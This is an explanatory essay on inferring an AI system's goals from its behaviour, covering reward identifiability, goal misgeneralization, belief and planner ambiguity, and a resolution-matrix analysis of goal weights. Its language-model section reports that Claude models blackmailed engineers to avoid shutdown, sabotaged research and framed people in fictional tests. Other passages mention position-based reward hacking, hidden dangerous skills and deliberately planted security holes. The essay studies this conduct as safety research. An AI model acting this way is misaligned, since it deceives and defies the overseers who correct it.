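When transition probabilities change, reward functions that differ only by redistribution can predict different behavior. In the earlier example of a job that succeeds 90 percent of the time, rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure gave the same average as rewards of 0.5 and 4.5. If the agent's alternative is worth 0.8, it submits the job under either function. If the success rate then rises to 99 percent, submitting is worth 0.99 under the first function but only 0.54 under the second, so an agent with the second function stops submitting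 jobs. A smaller improvement requires more extreme rewards to change the agent's choice. If the success rate rises only to 90.1 percent, an agent with rewards of −19.1 for success and 180.9 for failure stops submitting jobs, because the average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

Skalse and Abate give an example of an agent moving around a grid. On a slippery floor, an agent that steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Two reward functions can both give an average of 1 for stepping right and −1 for stepping left on this floor. But on a floor with good grip, one rewards only steps to the right and the other only steps to the left.

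### How likely the worst case is

A diameter of 1 means that the fitting set contains pairs of reward functions that are as different as possible, or arbitrarily close to it. It doesn't measure how common such pairs are. The functions that reverse a prediction after a tiny change are strange. For example, with X = 1,000, the reward function assigns 901 to entering B, −99 to each step spent there and −1,000 to leaving.

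How likely a reversal is depends on which fitting functions an analyst considers plausible. If Φ(A) stays at 0, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reverses the prediction whenever Φ(B) is above about 11. If Φ(B) is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, a reversal is impossible. If the range is −20 to 20, the chance is 22 percent, and if it is −1,000 to 1,000, the chance is 49 percent. The behavior at γ = 0.9 fits all of these potentials equally well, so it can't help the analyst choose a range.

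Skalse and Abate discuss restricting which reward functions the analyst considers. If the analyst considers only functions that reward a single transition, for example, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, and Theorems 54 and 55 no longer apply. This helps only if the agent's true reward function belongs to that class.

The harm also depends on how the observer will use the inferred goal. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most methods pick an arbitrary goal from the fitting set and treat it as the truth. They propose defining a loss for the intended use, such as planning in an environment with new transition probabilities, and choosing the option whose worst loss over the fitting set is smallest. That smallest worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use.

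Suppose the software job has only two candidate reward functions, one with values of 1 and 0 and the other with values of 0.5 and 4.5. An observer must choose whether to submit or decline on the agent's behalf at 99 percent reliability. Submitting risks a loss of 0.26, and declining risks a loss of 0.19. Submitting 42 percent of the time lowers the worst-case loss to 0.11. At the original 90 percent reliability, an observer with the same data and candidates would submit and risk no loss.

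These theorems are about which policies are best under each reward function after the change, so they predict behavior only if the agent works out a new best policy. A neural network with fixed weights may instead repeat the habits it learned. Its behavior in new situations then depends on how training shaped those habits, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Trained agents that pursued a different goal

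The first demonstrations came from video games, including the coin experiment mentioned earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching it and no other reward. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 different levels, they played well. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the goal it was trained on.

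The agents' behavior on the training levels fit at least three goals: reach the coin, reach the wall, and move right. Moving the coin ruled out the first. To separate the other two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agents reached the wall, they ran through it and kept going, which fits moving right. The agents also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

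An agent can also reach the coin without aiming for it, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The failure was easy to prevent once the researchers knew which goals to separate. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes the more automatic remedy of concentrating training on levels where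 the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In its experiments, agents from nearly all training setups scored well on levels that didn't separate the intended goal from a substitute. On levels that did, agents that scored low on the intended goal scored high on the substitute, although nobody had rewarded them for it.

More recent work suggests that the goals agents acquire follow regular patterns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze. Some trained on only one object, while others later trained on a second. The researchers then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Training had given the agents no reason to prefer one unfamiliar object to another, so they could have chosen erratically.

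The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the probability of each choice, as in the Boltzmann model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Agents that had trained on two objects, one after the other, still favored features of the first, even if the second didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents that have just finished the same training task can therefore differ in what they pursue next, and an observer who knows their training histories can partly predict how. Brown and Young built a model that makes such predictions from the sequence of training tasks alone.

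Predicting which feature an agent will follow is harder. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more in that case. Both teams used simple mazes and small image-processing networks, and it isn't clear how far their findings apply to larger systems.

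### Language models that matched on one test

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate throughout, but the model learned to choose by position instead of content, and its behavior also changed on kinds of questions it had not trained on.

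Even varied and correct training answers may not determine which goal a model learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to label computer code using labels that are always correct. The model could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and the two differ only on adversarial code that would mislead the engineer.

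The most detailed evidence from a production system comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes an effort to correct misbehavior in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Rewriting the training responses to include reasoning about ethics reduced it to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 percent.

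By that measure the problem was almost gone. But automated audits covering a broader range of situations showed no matching improvement. The researchers concluded that training on cases like those in the test is risky, because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

The next experiment used very different training data, consisting of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant never has to make the choice itself. A version of the model trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations scored nearly the same on the original tests as the version trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, but it did better on the broader audit.

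The two versions had similar rates of misbehavior, but this is weaker than a match in complete policies. They may have answered individual prompts differently, and a closer look at the original transcripts might have told them apart. The experiment also doesn't show what either version was trying to achieve. One explanation is that the first version learned a narrow rule for recognizable test scenarios, while the second learned something closer to the principles behind it. Kutasov and colleagues favor an account like this, but say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

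The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, had a rate of zero on the same family of tests. In situations far from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The models also differ in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

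## What if the system's beliefs and way of choosing are unknown too?

If an observer doesn't know what a system believes or how it turns goals into choices, any goal can fit its behavior, including the exact opposite of the true one. The theorems about fitting sets assume that the observer knows which behavioral model the agent follows, and that the agent expects the same transition probabilities as the observer does. With a real AI system, the observer has to infer the beliefs, the way of choosing, and the goal from the same record of behavior.

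### Trading beliefs against utilities

In decision theory, an outcome's utility is the value an agent places on it. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes each option, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest total. Its choices depend on its beliefs and utilities only through these products.

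Suppose an AI assistant has to decide whether to hold a concert outdoors or indoors. Two assistants with different beliefs and different utilities can value both options identically:

| Choice | First assistant: utility in rain / if dry | Expected utility, rain at 1/2 | Second assistant: utility in rain / if dry | Expected utility, rain at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 / 10 | 5 | 0 / 6.67 | 5 |
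| Indoors | 6 / 6 | 6 | 12 / 4 | 6 |

The second assistant thinks rain is half as likely as the first does. Its utilities are twice as high in rain and two thirds as high in dry weather. These differences cancel, because 1/4 · 2 and 3/4 · 2/3 both equal 1/2. The same holds for any other list of options, so we can't distinguish the two assistants by their choices between plans or bets on the weather.

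Ordinary evidence about the weather doesn't tell the two assistants apart either. If both see dark clouds, which are twice as common before rain as before dry weather, each doubles its odds of rain, and they still agree on which option is best. But they disagree if a forecaster they both trust completely puts the chance of rain at 30 percent. The first assistant then values the outdoor concert at 7 and the indoor one at 6, so it chooses the outdoor concert, while the second values them at 4.7 and 6.4 and chooses the indoor one.

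An observer can remove the ambiguity by assuming that an indoor concert is worth the same in any weather. Only the first assistant fits that assumption. Economists who infer beliefs from bets make a similar one, that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines how their assumption fails. In one example, a political expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, but thinks this would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterward. Her bets are therefore a misleading guide to what she expects.

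Sometimes an observer can detect the problem because the bets contradict each other. Baccelli describes a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that he thinks has an even chance of killing her. If she died, he would become more cautious about money. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10 percent chance and can happen only if she survives than bet on her death. For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death. The bets in the concert example don't contradict each other, because the second assistant's utilities differ from the first's by a constant factor in each kind of weather.

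Baccelli concludes that identifying beliefs requires preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. A language model will readily state such preferences, but its answers are also behavior, and its goal may influence them.

The ambiguity affects what developers of AI systems should do. A coding agent that never makes backups may think data loss is very unlikely, or it may not care about losing the user's data. Telling it the true failure rate would correct the mistaken belief but wouldn't make it care about the data.

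### Two world models behind the same decisions

Even an observer who knows an agent's utilities can fail to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that tries to maximize a utility the observer can measure. The agent chooses its actions according to its world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. The paper also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its actions in the familiar environment.

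Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI can't see which type it is treating. Blood pressure is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the others. Treatment 0 works for types 3 and 4, and treatment 1 works for types 1, 2 and 4, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

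Now suppose the patients also take a second drug that sets everyone's reading to 1. The earlier data show how the treatments work for types 1 and 4, who had that reading anyway. They don't show how the treatments work for types 2, 3 and 5 at a reading of 1, and two world models can fill this gap differently:

| Situation | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
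| After it, first model | 20% | 80% |
| After it, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model keeps prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with the second model switches to treatment 0. No record from before the second drug can show which model the AI has.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how much we can infer from the record. The preference gap is the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, as the AI sees it after the change. Among the 40 percent of patients whose reading was already 1, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for the remaining 60 percent and treatment 0 works for all of them, so the gap is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the reverse holds for those patients, and the gap is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. Without any data, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The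 record narrows that range, but the AI could still prefer either treatment.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out an option, the observer must find another that is better under every world model consistent with the data. This is possible only if the new situation resembles common cases in the old data. Suppose 90 percent of patients in the old data had a reading of 1, and treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. In the worst case for treatment 1, it would fail for all the other patients and treatment 0 would work for all of them. Treatment 1's success rate would still be higher by 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

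Data from several environments tighten the bounds, but the bounds loosen if the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment are only roughly right. When Bellot and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.1 in the AI's probabilities, the two worst cases fell to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the worst cases return to −1, and no record of past behavior can rule anything out.

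They also consider whether an AI intends to be fair, meaning that it expects a patient would have the same outcome if they belonged to another group. Any behavior is compatible with the AI expecting no difference, and also with it expecting a large one. Observers therefore can't tell from its decisions alone that it intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a goal

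We assumed that the medical AI chooses whatever it thinks is best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption as well in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the complete policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. They discuss human agents, but the mathematics applies to machines too.

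Many pairs always fit. Take an assistant that answers every factual question correctly:

- It may value truth and choose the answer it values most.
- It may value falsehood and choose the answer it values least.
- It may have a planner that produces these answers whatever its reward function is.
- It may value giving exactly the answers it gives, whatever they are.

A planner that ignores its reward function is compatible with every possible goal, so the policy alone can't rule out any of them. This is still true when the agent chooses noisily. For example, in a one-step choice, a Boltzmann agent with β = 3 behaves exactly like one with β = −3 and the opposite rewards.

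Testing the agent in new environments can't distinguish these pairs. An agent that wants the opposite of R and always does what is worst by its own standards behaves like a rational agent that wants R in every environment. Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agents weren't aiming for it, but only because the researchers assumed that the agents were skilled at pursuing their goals.

An observer who knows the complete policy can predict everything the agent will do without choosing between these pairs. The choice matters when someone wants to improve on the agent's behavior or change the agent. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano makes this point about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. With a perfect model of a person, a machine can imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, it must identify the mistakes, and which actions count as mistakes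 depends on the planner. Christiano considers this problem wide open even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do in every situation.

The same problem arises when developers make an AI system more capable. Suppose a coding agent leaves a security hole in 2 percent of its programs. It may be trying to write secure code and occasionally failing, or planting holes whenever it expects no one to notice. More skill would lower the rate in the first case and might raise it in the second.

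Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show how large a loss the ambiguity can cause. Suppose an observer picks a policy to serve the agent's goal. If the goal is R, the loss is the best possible value under R minus the policy's value under R. If the goal is −R, the loss is the policy's value under R minus the worst possible value under R. The two losses add up to the whole range between best and worst, so at least one is half the range or more. In the two-state world, values under R1 run from 0 to 10. A policy worth 7 under R1 loses 3 if the goal is R1 and 7 if it is −R1. No policy guarantees a loss below 5. This is called a "no free lunch" result because nothing can be learned about the goal without assumptions about the planner.

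### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and argue that even preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the system's true goals and way of choosing.

Running a planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a planner that ignores its reward function, or into a reward function that favors whatever the agent does. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as possible. Reversing the true pair also adds little complexity, since it takes only a minus sign in front of the reward function and a planner that looks for the smallest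 value instead of the largest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is probably more complex than the empty ones, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes and how serious each one was. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a shopper's preferences has to include how much of each price was due to the bias, and the shopper's behavior doesn't show this.

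The conjecture may not hold for all machines. The shortest description of how a chess program plays is probably its search procedure and its rule for scoring positions, since a list of its moves in every position would be vastly longer. The true pair is then about as simple as any other. Simplicity still wouldn't clearly favor it, because the reversed pair and the empty ones need only a few more lines of code, and their length depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a 10-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, so an arbitrary choice of language could determine which pair is judged most probable.

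### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or reasonable planning, and that observations can't supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. But the shared assumptions are about people and may not suit an AI system.

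One possible assumption is that the system is competent, meaning that it does better than chance at achieving its goal. This rules out the reversed planner and the planner that ignores its reward function. It doesn't rule out a reward function that favors whatever the system does, because any system is perfectly competent by that measure. Ruling that out requires a second assumption, such as that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the action.

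The competence assumption can also fail in high-stakes cases. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack those skills or may be hiding them. An observer who assumes the model is trying to score well will conclude in either case that it lacks them.

Developers know an AI system's training data and the reward function it was trained on, and they can study earlier versions of the system. Nobody has comparable information about a person. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much it would help to know how the training reward relates to the goal the system acquired. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health instead of the measured outcome. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both worst cases for the preference gap are −1. If the observer knows that, for every treatment and blood pressure, the AI counts as healthy at least 90 percent of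 the patients who do well by the measured outcome, the bounds improve to −0.64 and −0.82. The gain is modest, and the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

The 90 percent figure also needs a source. The training reward alone isn't enough to establish it, because systems with different goals can earn the same reward. But researchers can train many systems and study what they learn, which they can't do with people. Brown and Young's maze experiments, in which training histories partly predicted which objects an agent would pursue, are a step toward this. Their success in predicting new choices, though, supports only the combination of the Boltzmann model and the preferences they inferred with it, and reversing both would have produced the same predictions.

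Knowing how a system was trained makes some pairs of goal and planner much less likely, but those pairs still fit the observed behavior. This knowledge is therefore useful mainly as evidence about which goals and planners are plausible, like priors in other inverse problems.

### How wrong the behavioral model can be

In practice, observers choose a simple behavioral model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong the model can be. They suppose that the observer assumes one model while the agent follows another, and that the observer picks a reward function that would produce the agent's policy under the assumed model. They count the error as tolerable if the inferred reward function always ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. A weaker standard requires only that the two functions have the same best policies.

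For the inferred rewards to rank policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β, which Skalse and Abate call the temperature (Theorem 57). A wrong β only rescales the rewards, which doesn't change how they rank policies.

Suppose instead that an agent with reward function R1 in the two-state world is more careful in A than in B, with β = 3 in A and β = 1 in B, while the observer assumes β = 1 in both. The agent moves from A to B 95 percent of the time and stays in B 73 percent of the time. The observer infers the correct difference between staying and moving in B, but concludes that staying in A is 3 worse than moving, when it is actually 1 worse. If the agent starts in B 60 percent of the time and in A otherwise, always staying falls short of the best policy by 4 under R1, and always moving falls short by about 5.1. Under the inferred reward function, always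 staying falls short by 12 and always moving still falls short by about 5.1, so the observer wrongly concludes that always moving is better.

The observer in this example still identifies the best policy, and this holds more generally (Theorem 56). If only the best policies matter, the Boltzmann model tolerates any agent that takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. The Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models each preserve the ranking only if the error is in their own noise parameter.

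An observer who assumes the agent chooses optimally interprets every mistake as a preference. The optimality model is not robust to any error in its account of how the agent chooses, under either standard (Theorem 58). As with R1 and R3, reward functions that fit the same optimal behavior can rank policies differently, so the ranking can be wrong even when the model is right. Under the weaker standard, the model works if it is exactly right, but not otherwise.

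Errors about the agent's beliefs are equally serious. The transition probabilities in the formula for Q are the ones the agent uses to make decisions. If the observer gets these probabilities or the discount factor slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 or more away from the true one on the STARC scale from 0 to 1 (Theorems 73 and 74). At 0.5, the two functions are almost unrelated. These worst cases depend on the same extreme reward functions as the results on changing environments.

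Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy, which are unavoidable when an observer estimates it from a sample. A useful behavioral model should therefore turn a small error in the policy into at most a small error in the inferred goal, which is Hadamard's third condition for a well-posed problem. They prove that this condition fails for every behavioral model in which the policy changes continuously with the rewards, including the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models (Theorem 72). For any distance between policies, however small, there are two reward functions that are almost as different as possible but produce policies within that distance of each other.

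The failure comes from agents that are nearly indifferent between outcomes. If all the rewards in R1 are multiplied by 0.001, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 picks the action that ends in B 50.025 percent of the time. If the rewards have the opposite sign, it does so 49.975 percent of the time. The two agents have opposite goals, and the distance between their reward functions is 1, but an observer who recorded a million choices in one state would get the direction of the preference wrong about 31 percent of the time.

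The proof uses only reward functions close to zero, which Skalse and Abate expect to be rare. They suggest requiring rewards to have some minimum size. This is reasonable for a system that clearly prefers some outcomes, but it doesn't help an observer looking for a slight tendency, such as a weak preference for avoiding shutdown, because it rules out the small rewards that would represent one.

### Whether there is a true answer

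So far, the observer has been looking for a true pair of planner and goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether we should think of goals that way. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this helps us predict its behavior. For example, we can say that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this is useful whatever goes on in the bear's brain.

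McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, formalize part of this idea mathematically. They describe a system's beliefs and goal together as an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system need not be able to see. Such an interpretation is permissible if the system's behavior maximizes the chance of at least one success in that environment. The imaginary environment can differ greatly from the real one.

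They prove that every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be a trivial one. They also show that a system's behavior is uniquely optimal under some interpretation exactly when that behavior is deterministic. Such an interpretation can assume an environment where the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. This resembles the reward function that favors whatever the agent does, and it works equally well for a thermostat, a chess program and a falling rock. An observer therefore can't identify agents by checking whether their behavior is optimal for some goal.

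Another result shows how closely beliefs and goals are connected. Suppose an agent needs only one success. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9, which puts it in situation X, and otherwise fails, which puts it in situation Y. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The best choice is always B, because a second success is worth nothing to the agent. Someone watching might conclude that the agent is sure it is in Y, when it thinks X is nine times as likely.

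Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out this important part of his view, and it has no way to rank the interpretations it permits. They suspect that the missing part has to do with limits on memory and computation, since an interpretation that explains a system's errors as well as its successes would be more informative.

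*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay that discusses Dennett, distinguishes treating people as agents to predict them from treating them as agents to find out what they want and give it to them. A stance that works for prediction may not reveal what people want, because many planner-reward pairs predict equally well. Christiano suspects that cognitive science may never establish what a person "really" wants, and may instead show that the question wasn't well defined.

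The opposing view is that goals are real states inside a system, so two systems with identical behavior can have different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half. Or she may want Bob to win, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from his confidence and calls because it is below one half. The two versions of Alice make the same decision but run different algorithms.

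An observer who reads Alice's algorithm can apparently work out what she wants, but only if they know what its parts represent. A variable labeled as her chance of winning might represent something else, and a neural network has no labels. Even when a program is fully known, the sign of its goal may be a matter of convention, because the same program can be described as minimizing a function or as maximizing the negative of that function.

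Other differences between planner-reward pairs are more than convention. If a chess program has a separate search procedure and scoring rule, engineers can give it more time to search, and it will get better at reaching positions that score highly. They can also change the scoring rule, and it will pursue different positions with the same skill. A table that lists the program's move for every position has no such separate parts. The program and the table have identical policies, but only the program's mechanism gives us a reason to prefer one way of dividing its policy into a planner and a goal. We would need to study a language model's internal workings to learn whether it is more like the program or the table, and the answer may differ among its apparent goals.

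## Which parts of a goal can a behavioral record resolve?

A behavioral record determines some combinations of a goal's components and leaves others completely undetermined. For example, it may determine the sum of two weights exactly but place no limit on their difference. It may also determine a combination only in principle, because a little noise in the record would make the estimate unreliable. In the late 1960s, geophysicists developed a method for telling these cases apart, which can be applied to goals with some changes.

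### Averages instead of exact values

The geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert studied measurements that each describe the whole Earth in a single number, such as its mass or the frequency of one of its natural vibrations. In 1967 they proved that if any model of the Earth fits a finite set of independent measurements of this kind, infinitely many do, and these differ in infinitely many independent ways. Backus and Gilbert (1968) asked what all the fitting models have in common. They showed how to check whether a set of measurements determines the Earth's structure except for fine detail, and how to find the smallest detail the data can resolve at each depth.

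Masters, in *Geophysical inverse problems*, gives a simple example with two measurements, the Earth's mass M and its moment of inertia C, which measures how hard it is to change the planet's spin. If the density ρ depends only on the distance r from the center, then

M = 4π ∫ ρ(r) r² dr and C = (8π/3) ∫ ρ(r) r⁴ dr

Each measurement gives one weighted average of Earth's density. The mass gives about 5.5 grams per cubic centimeter, with weights proportional to r². The moment of inertia gives about 4.6, with weights proportional to r⁴, which favor the outer layers more. The density must therefore generally decrease from the center outward, although neither average gives the density at any particular depth.

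An analyst can get other weighted averages of density by multiplying each measurement by some number and adding the results. If the weights in the combined average formed a sharp spike at one depth, the sum would be the density at that depth. A finite set of measurements can't produce a perfect spike, so the analyst looks for the narrowest peak available. The UC San Diego course notes *A brief look at resolution analysis* derive the best multipliers for any target depth. With only the mass and moment of inertia, every set of weights is a combination of r² and r⁴. These are all zero at the Earth's center (r = 0), so no combination of the two measurements can isolate the density there.

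### The null space and the resolution matrix

When the unknowns are a finite list of numbers, we can write the forward map as

d = Gm

Here m is the list of unknowns, d is the list of measurements, and G is a matrix. Each row of G gives the weights of the unknowns in one measurement. The null space of G contains every change n to the unknowns that leaves all the measurements the same (Gn = 0). The row space contains every linear combination of the rows.

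The data determine a weighted sum of the unknowns if and only if the sum's list of weights lies in the row space. In that case, the list is a combination of the rows, and the same combination of the measurements gives the sum. Otherwise, the null space contains a change to m that alters the sum, and adding a suitable multiple of that change can give the sum any value without affecting the data.

An analyst who wants a single estimate needs a rule that turns measurements back into unknowns. Such a rule is a matrix G⁺, called a generalized inverse, and there are many to choose from. Menke (2014), in *Resolution and Covariance in Generalized Least Squares Inversion*, finds out what an estimate means by substituting the forward map into it:

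m_est = G⁺d = (G⁺G) m_true

The product G⁺G is the resolution matrix. If it is the identity matrix, each estimate equals the true value when the data have no noise. Otherwise each estimate mixes several true values. Each row of the matrix gives the weights of the true values in one estimate, and each column shows how one true value spreads over all the estimates. People usually call the estimates weighted averages of the true values, though Menke points out that this is strictly correct only if the weights in the row add up to 1.

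The resolution matrix doesn't account for noise, so the analyst also needs the singular values of G. The space of unknowns has a set of perpendicular directions that G maps to perpendicular changes in the data. Each singular value is the size of the change in the data when the unknowns change by 1 along one of these directions. A direction with a singular value of zero belongs to the null space. If the value is small but not zero, the data do contain information about that direction, but recovering it requires dividing by the small value, which also amplifies the noise.

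### A goal with three weights

Suppose an assistant's goal consists of three weights, on helpfulness, approval and brevity, and the utility of a reply is the weighted sum of its scores on these features. If the assistant is a Boltzmann agent with β = 1, its log-odds of choosing one reply over another (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal the difference in their utilities. The log-odds are therefore linear in the weights, and each kind of choice adds a row to G containing the differences between the two replies' scores on the three features.

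Now suppose that helpfulness and approval always vary together in the record, because the graders approve of exactly the replies that help. The observer sees one kind of choice in which a reply is better by 1 on both, written (1,1,0), and another in which the replies differ only in brevity, written (0,0,1). The smallest weights that fit the data come from the generalized inverse Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹, where Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped. The resolution matrix is then:

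| Estimated weight on | True helpfulness | True approval | True brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observer recovers the weight on brevity exactly, but its estimates for helpfulness and approval both equal the average of those two true weights. For example, suppose one assistant gives no weight to approval, with weights of (2,0,1) on helpfulness, approval and brevity, and another gives no weight to helpfulness, with weights of (0,2,1). Both choose the more helpful and better-liked reply with log-odds of 2, or 88 percent of the time, and the shorter reply with log-odds of 1, or 73 percent of the time. The observer therefore estimates (1,1,1) for both.

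An observer who reported that the assistant cares equally about helpfulness and approval would be wrong in both cases. The data show only that the weights on helpfulness and approval add up to 2 and that the weight on brevity is 1. The difference between the first two weights lies outside the row space, so it could be any number, including 2 or −2.

Geophysicists test for this kind of mistake with a method Menke calls "squeezing". The analyst refits the model without some feature and checks whether the fit gets worse. If it doesn't, the data give no reason to believe in the feature. In this example, forcing the weight on approval to zero gives (2,0,1) and forcing the weight on helpfulness to zero gives (0,2,1), and both fit perfectly. Fitting the record requires at least one of the two motives, but not a particular one.

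More choices of the same kinds would improve the estimates of 2 and 1 but would not change the resolution matrix. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study goals of this form, with one weight per feature, in tasks with many steps. They show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave part of the goal undetermined, because the environment limits which differences between features can occur. Their teaching method therefore looks first for environments that rule out different goals, then picks the questions. With the same budget, it led to better decisions in new environments than spreading the questions evenly.

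In the three-weight example, one new kind of choice is enough to resolve all three weights. Suppose a user is proud of a flawed plan. Pointing out the flaw scores 1 higher on helpfulness and 1 lower on approval than praising the plan, so this choice adds the row (1,−1,0). The assistant that cares about helpfulness points out the flaw 88 percent of the time, and the one that cares about approval does so 12 percent of the time. With the new row, the resolution matrix is the identity. The weight on approval is half the difference between the log-odds for (1,1,0) and for (1,−1,0). If each measured log-odds has an independent error of typical size σ, the error in the weight is only about 0.7σ.

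### The trade-off between sharpness and noise

Suppose the observer never sees a choice like that. The closest available is one in which the reply that is better by 1 on helpfulness is better by only 0.9 on approval, written (1,0.9,0). This row isn't a multiple of (1,1,0), so the resolution matrix is again the identity, and in principle the observer can recover all three weights:

approval weight = 10 · [log-odds for (1,1,0) − log-odds for (1,0.9,0)]

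Subtracting the two measurements cancels helpfulness and leaves a tenth of the weight on approval, so the observer has to multiply the difference by 10 to recover that weight. The difference between two independent errors has a typical size of 1.4σ, so the error in the approval weight is about 14σ. Apart from brevity, the singular values are 1.95 for a direction in which the weights on helpfulness and approval rise together and 0.05 for one in which they move in opposite directions, and the large error comes from the second direction.

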